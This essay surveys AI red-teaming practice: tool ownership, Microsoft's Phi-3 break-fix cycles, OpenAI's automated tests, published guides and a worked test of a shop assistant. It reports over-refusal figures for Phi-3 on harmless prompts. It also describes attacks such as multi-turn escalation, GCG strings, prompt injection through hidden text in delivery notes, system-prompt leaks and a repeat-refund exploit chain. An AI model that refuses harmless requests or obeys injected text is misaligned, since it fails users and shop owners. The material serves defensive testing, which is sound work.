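Large technology companies now own several of the best-known tools for testing AI products. Microsoft makes PyRIT and Nvidia makes garak. Promptfoo "is now part of OpenAI", according to its GitHub page. Promptfoo's code remains open source, so anyone can use and change it.

Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, wrote that teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on Promptfoo and promised that it would keep supporting models from other companies. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents at work. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it was winding down Evals, its own testing product, and recommended Promptfoo in its place.

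A company can therefore build an agent on OpenAI's model, run it on OpenAI's platform and test it with OpenAI's tool. This convenience may lead the company to test more often. But OpenAI benefits when its own models do well in such tests and its competitors' models do badly. None of these sources offers evidence that this interest has influenced the results. Outsiders can inspect the open-source tests, but they would find it harder to notice missing ones. OpenAI gave independent judgement as a reason for hiring outside testers in 2024, and the same reasoning applies to tools.

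CrowdStrike announced on November 3, 2026 that it had agreed to buy Dreadnode and Fiddler AI, which monitors AI agents. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, cites a Wall Street Journal report of the combined price and adds that Fiddler probably accounts for about four fifths of it, which would leave roughly $100 million for Dreadnode. CrowdStrike expects to complete the purchase in the quarter ending January 31, 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026). In early December, a German investor site's *CrowdStrike Aktie* still described the deal as pending.

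Dreadnode's findings will appear as recommended rules in Falcon Guardian, a CrowdStrike product that controls what AI agents may do. Vijil sells modules that block attacks and suggest repairs after DART has found a weakness. A customer may get a flaw fixed sooner this way, but the seller also earns more when its test finds something to fix. Consultancies that use human testers can have the same incentive if they also sell repairs.

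Dreadnode has also published detailed data comparing people to programs, including Crucible's records. If the sale goes through, CrowdStrike will decide whether to keep publishing such data.

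## How testers combine tools and people

Dreadnode and CrowdStrike sell automated testing, but both expect people to check what their programs find. Some testing teams pass work between people and programs much more often. Microsoft and OpenAI have described how they do this, and their accounts together cover eight stages.

| Stage | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harms to look for | Testers, guided by a company-wide standard | Staff set the first priorities, and outside experts refine or widen them |
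| Map the product | Testers, sometimes with a program that scans the services behind it | Staff brief the testers on the model and its safeguards |
| Scan broadly | PyRIT, with public jailbreaks and a language model as attacker | Attacker models and existing automatic tests |
| Follow up odd results and attack chains | Testers, by hand | Outside experts, often with open-ended instructions |
| Vary and repeat what worked | PyRIT | A language model that writes variations on the testers' prompts |
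| Judge severity | PyRIT scores the replies, and testers correct the scores | Testers rate the risk, and staff compare the reply with company policy |
| Fix | The team that trains the model, or the product's developers | Staff, who strengthen the safeguards or retrain the model |
| Rerun the attacks | Benchmarks and testers, in the next round | Automatic tests, on later models |

Manual and automated testing don't always happen in the same order. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI decides for each subject whether to test by hand or with existing automatic tests, depending on how much it trusts those tests. OpenAI also distinguishes an issue, such as hate speech, from a specific example of it and from the attack that produces the example. It says that people can find all three and that programs can produce examples and attacks in larger numbers. In this account, people decide what counts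 as an issue, as they did for the automated attackers of 2024 to 2026.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycles

Phi-3 is a family of small language models that Microsoft released in April 2024. Microsoft taught them to refuse harmful requests through repeated rounds of attack and repair, which it calls a break-fix cycle. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes each round. The training team collected examples of safe behaviour and retrained the model on them. Automatic benchmarks helped the team choose the best retrained versions to send to Microsoft's AI red team. The red team attacked these versions and reported the weaknesses, and the training team prepared new examples to correct them.

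The red team worked independently of the training team. It took its categories of harm from the company standard, so they didn't necessarily match the harms in the training examples. A team that tests only for the harms it trained against will miss any it forgot to include in training.

The red team imitated two kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Single message | Conversation of five or eight turns |
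|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Asks directly for harmful content | GPT-4 plays the attacker, through PyRIT |
| Intermediate | Hides the same requests in encodings or public jailbreaks | Testers get the model used to saying yes, or start with harmless questions and escalate |

Testers ran the intermediate attacker's conversations by hand. PyRIT scored the replies, and the testers checked its scores and corrected them where necessary. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, PyRIT now also runs Crescendo, the best-known method of escalating from harmless questions, so a program can attempt the conversations that people handled in 2024.

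After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average. Microsoft measured this on prompts the red team had used, and the red team's reports had shaped the training, so the figure probably overstates the models' resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Microsoft also compared the models before and after the whole cycle, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the testers, PyRIT or more safety training.

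Fixing a model's safety flaws can also make it refuse harmless requests. Microsoft ran XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts and 26.4% of the harmless ones, while Phi-3-medium refused 79% of the harmful prompts and 12.4% of the harmless ones. A shop that trained its assistant to resist refund fraud might start turning away customers with broken kettles, so every retest should include ordinary requests.

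The red team that tested Phi-3.5 in four languages recruited fluent speakers to test it by hand, because few people had done this kind of testing before. Well-known jailbreaks typically failed in every language, but role-play over several messages produced violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four, including English. A scan using only well-known jailbreaks would therefore have made the model look safer than it was. People did all of the testing, so the results don't show whether an automated attacker would also have found the weakness.

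The team spent two weeks on a later model, Phi-4, and found several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed with further training. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) doesn't say whether people or tools found them. In one automated attack it describes, the testers used GCG, a program that searches for strings of text that break a model, to produce strings that worked on Phi-3-medium, but the same strings did not work on Phi-4. Rerunning old attacks word for word shows whether those attacks still work, but a new search against the new model might succeed.

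### From a tester's prompt to an automatic test

In its version of the cycle, OpenAI turns testers' discoveries into tests it can repeat. Outside testers record each prompt and reply, the type of problem, a risk rating and often their reasons for it. Staff then decide whether the reply breaks a policy, and OpenAI builds an automatic test starting from the useful prompts.

Ahmad and colleagues describe how this worked for DALL·E 3, an image generator that receives its requests from a language model. Testers with open-ended instructions found gaps in how the system handled misleading images, sexually explicit content and self-harm. OpenAI picked some of these areas and had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers'. A classifier, also built on GPT-4, then checked whether the language model refused each bad request or rewrote it sufficiently before DALL·E 3 generated an image.

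The weakness is that GPT-4 both wrote the prompts and judged the results, which garak's documentation advises against. The new prompts also build on what the testers found, so if nobody had thought to ask for self-harm imagery, a thousand variations on the other prompts would not have tested for it.

Testers' discoveries can also lead to a different kind of test. Testers noticed that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64. OpenAI then built tests to measure how well the model could encrypt or compress a passage so that another model could recover it.

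One reason for this approach, according to Ahmad and colleagues, is that outside testing takes a lot of time and money and its results go out of date as the model changes, whereas OpenAI can cheaply rerun an automatic test on the next version. They also note that testing an early model without safeguards shows what it is capable of, but some findings will be obsolete by release. Testing the released product gives the most realistic results, but only after customers have started using it. A company like the online shop could avoid much of this problem by keeping a test copy with the same tools and rules as the live assistant.

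### Guidance on who should do what

Published guides describe mostly the same stages of testing but give less detail on who should carry them out. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) treats automated tools as central and relies on human experts for subtler problems. It comes from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes free advice on software security. OWASP also has a newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which is listed first on its project page, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*.

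The manual was open for public comment in July 2026, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it. Its eight phases run from planning, reconnaissance and mapping through the attacks to reporting and repair. In one phase, testers check whether a successful attack can outlast a single conversation, for example by corrupting an agent's memory. A scanner that starts a new conversation for each message would miss these lasting effects. The accounts from Microsoft and OpenAI have no clear equivalent of this phase.

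The manual also recommends measuring a test's false-positive rate and its recall, the share of existing flaws it finds. Recall is hard to measure on a real product because nobody knows how many flaws exist. Testers can plant some and count how many a tool or person finds, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. In the manual's last phase, testers pair each confirmed attack with a rule for detecting it in live use and add the attack to the tests that run whenever the software changes. NeuralTrust's summary doesn't divide the phases between people and programs. The company also has a stake in the manual, whose appendix features one of its attack techniques.

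*AI security testing*, a guide from a separate OWASP project called the AI Exchange, goes a little further. It has testers define the objectives, understand the system and identify threats before they design any attacks, which they can then run by hand or automatically. According to the guide, tools help to design attack scenarios, run them and often score the risk, which seems to leave the first three steps mainly to people.

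The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is a government example. The first edition, from September 2024, has separate parts on automated tools and manual testing, and has testers try individual prompts before they attack the whole system. The current edition adds a worked test of a system that looks up documents before it answers. In an annex, the institute explains that it provides an example to follow because planning and carrying out attacks takes a high level of expertise.

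Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* warns that the roles and permissions in a PyRIT test are simulated, not controls that the system enforces. A PyRIT message in which the attacker claims to be the shop's manager tests whether the model believes the claim. To find out whether the refund tool checks who is asking, a tester has to try it from real accounts with different permissions.

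Training materials differ on whether tools or people should go first. 8kSec, a security training firm, describes garak as a fast first pass, after which a person should investigate the failures it finds and, ideally, turn them into repeatable tests. 0x4d31's online course *Automated AI Red Teaming at Scale* has people test first and then turns their findings into automated tests. The order can change what a test finds, even with the same tool and expert.

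### A worked test of the support assistant

Suppose the online shop hires one expert for 40 hours and gives the expert a scanner and a test copy of the support assistant that has its own customer accounts and payment ledger. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

If the expert starts with the scan, connecting the tool and selecting its standard attacks takes two hours. The tool sends 600 attacks 20 times each, or 12,000 in total. It also sends ten ordinary customer requests 20 times each, to check that the assistant still does its job. A language model judges the replies and raises 240 alerts.

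| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Alerts that survive review |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant repeats a customer's insult while objecting to it | 95 | 0 |
| The assistant quotes the refund policy, which is on the shop's website | 85 | 0 |
| The assistant promises a refund and never issues it | 30 | 30 |
| The assistant reveals its private instructions | 18 | 18 |
| Hidden text in a delivery note makes it email an order record to a stranger | 12 | 12 |
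| Total | 240 | 60 |

Reviewing the alerts takes 20 hours at five minutes each. The 60 that remain after review come from three flaws, and the leak of order records is clearly the worst. Writing the report takes four hours, which leaves 14 hours to follow up anything odd.

The scan also triggered a fourth flaw without raising an alert. One of the ordinary requests came from a test customer whose $95 kettle had arrived cracked. The assistant refunded $95, as the shop's rules allow, but it did so all 20 times the request was sent. The judge reviewed each reply separately and passed them all, while the ledger shows $1,900 in refunds on a $95 order.

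An expert who opens the ledger can trace how this happened:

1. Each email starts a new conversation, so the model doesn't remember earlier claims.
2. The order search returns the item and its price, but not past refunds.
3. The refund tool checks that each payment is within the $100 limit and goes to the right card, but it doesn't add the payments up.
4. The shop asks for no photograph on claims under $100, and the assistant tells this to anyone who asks.

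Each of these is harmless or defensible on its own, but together they let someone who has bought one kettle collect $95 as often as they like. None of the alerts points to the ledger, so an expert might reasonably spend all 14 remaining hours on the leaked order records.

Once the expert has found the chain, the tool can write the claim in 30 ways and send each version 20 times to test whether the wording matters and whether the assistant ever treats it as suspicious. These 600 messages would measure how reliably this fraud works but probably wouldn't uncover another, because automated attackers tend to repeat one trick.

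The expert and the shop's staff then judge severity. The staff who run the payments know how quickly someone would notice the money leaving, which the expert can't tell from the assistant's replies.

How many times to rerun an attack after the fix depends on the kind of fix. The shop can stop repeat refunds by having the refund tool add up past payments on an order. That code does the same thing every time, so a few tests should be enough. The leaked order records are harder to check if the shop's only fix is a new sentence in the model's instructions. If the attack fails in all 20 reruns, it might still succeed 14% of the time, because an attack with that success rate has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row:

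(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 0.05

To bring that upper limit down to 1%, the shop would need about 300 failed attempts in a row, assuming the attempts are independent. A program can run that many overnight after every change, but doing so by hand would be tedious for an expert.

### The same hours in a different order

Now suppose the expert spends 12 hours before the scan reading the refund tool's code and talking to the staff who handle refunds. The staff mention customers who claim twice for the same item, so the expert writes a check that reads the ledger and flags any order whose total refunds exceed its price. The expert also gives the judge the public refund policy so that the judge stops treating quotations from the policy as leaks.

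The tool sends the same messages as before. The 85 alerts about the public policy disappear, and the ledger check adds 19 new ones, one for each refund on the kettle after the first.

| | Scan first | Expert first |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours before the scan | 2 | 12 |
| Alerts | 240 | 174 |
| Alerts that survive review | 60 (25%) | 79 (45%) |
| Flaws behind them | 3 | 4 |
| Hours to review the alerts | 20 | 14.5 |
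| Hours to write the report | 4 | 4 |
| Hours left to follow up | 14 | 9.5 |
| Repeat refunds | Found only if the expert reads the ledger | Flagged by the ledger check |

Starting with the expert looks better in the table only because somebody mentioned repeat claims. Otherwise, the expert would have had 155 alerts to review instead of 174, and the scan wouldn't have flagged the repeat refunds. The expert would have had about 11 hours left to find them by chance, three fewer than after a scan-first test. The expert's early hours help most when the shop's staff know things about fraud that the tool's standard attacks don't cover.

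The other risk of starting with the expert is that they may have too little time to follow up on what they find. Suppose it takes 12 hours to work out what the hidden text in delivery notes can make the assistant do, such as whether it can also trigger refunds. Only the expert who starts after the scan has time for that. A shop could avoid much of the problem by running a small scan on the first day to show where the assistant is weak, and a full scan after the expert has written the checks.

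### What the scan costs the expert

Without a scan, the expert would have 36 of the 40 hours for testing by hand. Scanning first uses 22 of those 36 hours to set up the tool and review its alerts. It is worthwhile only if the three flaws the tool found matter more than what the expert would have found by hand in that time. The leaked order records might, if the expert would never have thought to look at delivery notes.

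Reviewing the 180 false alarms took 15 of the 20 hours. The expert could instead sort the alerts into the five groups in the table and read only five from each, which would take about two hours. But this could miss an exception within a group. If one of the 95 alerts about insults also contained another customer's phone number, a random sample of five would have about a 5% chance of including it.

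A list of alerts can also narrow an expert's attention to the kinds of problem the tool already looks for. Ahmad and colleagues see a benefit in steering testers, because starting hypotheses can "anchor the findings" of an exercise by giving a clear reason for each test. That helps when the hypotheses are good, but an expert who starts with a page of insults and leaked instructions may keep focusing on what the assistant says and forget to check what it pays out. It is unclear how strong this effect is among AI testers. As a precaution, the expert can list likely harms before looking at the scan results.

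Keeping the two apart has another advantage. If a program and an expert test the same product independently, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the expert finds 6 flaws, the program finds 8, and 2 appear on both lists, the estimate is

6 × 8 / 2 = 24

The program and the expert have found 12 different flaws, so about 12 more may remain. The method assumes that the expert is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the program found it. People and programs probably find different kinds of flaw, which would make the overlap small and the estimate too high. If the expert sees the program's list first, the overlap will grow and the estimate will be too low.

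### Evidence that combining finds more

A fair test would give the same product to experts alone, a program alone and a team with both, and allow the experts equal hours with and without the program. Li and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues and OpenAI all compared people with programs, but none reported a result for a mixed team.

In Crucible's records, players who used both methods did worse than those who used only programs. They may have switched because they were stuck, so the records are weak evidence about whether combining the methods helps.

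In the experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the contestants as a group broke every scenario, so adding the search program could not have raised the total. But the best individual broke 75% of the scenarios and the program broke 69%, so together they would have broken between 75% and 100%, depending on how much their successes overlapped. The program would have added little if it mostly broke scenarios that the person also broke.

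The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a test on Gemini 3.8 Flash that Damianakis and Psounis cite. An automated attacker succeeded in 40% of scenarios, and in 64% once testers chose its technique. But the testers already knew which technique to try. On an unfamiliar product, they might have picked the wrong one and made the attacker less effective.

Some real discoveries also needed both tools and people, such as depthfirst's attack on OpenClaw and the malicious file that Microsoft's testers wrote after scanning a video service. These cases show that people can build on a program's results, but not how often they do.

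A company could collect better evidence from its own tests, at little extra cost, by hiring two experts of similar skill, showing the scan results to only one of them until both have finished, and comparing what they find. A single comparison would prove very little, because testers differ so much. Over ten or twenty products, with the experts taking turns seeing the results first, the company would learn whether the scan helps its experts find serious flaws or only takes up their time.
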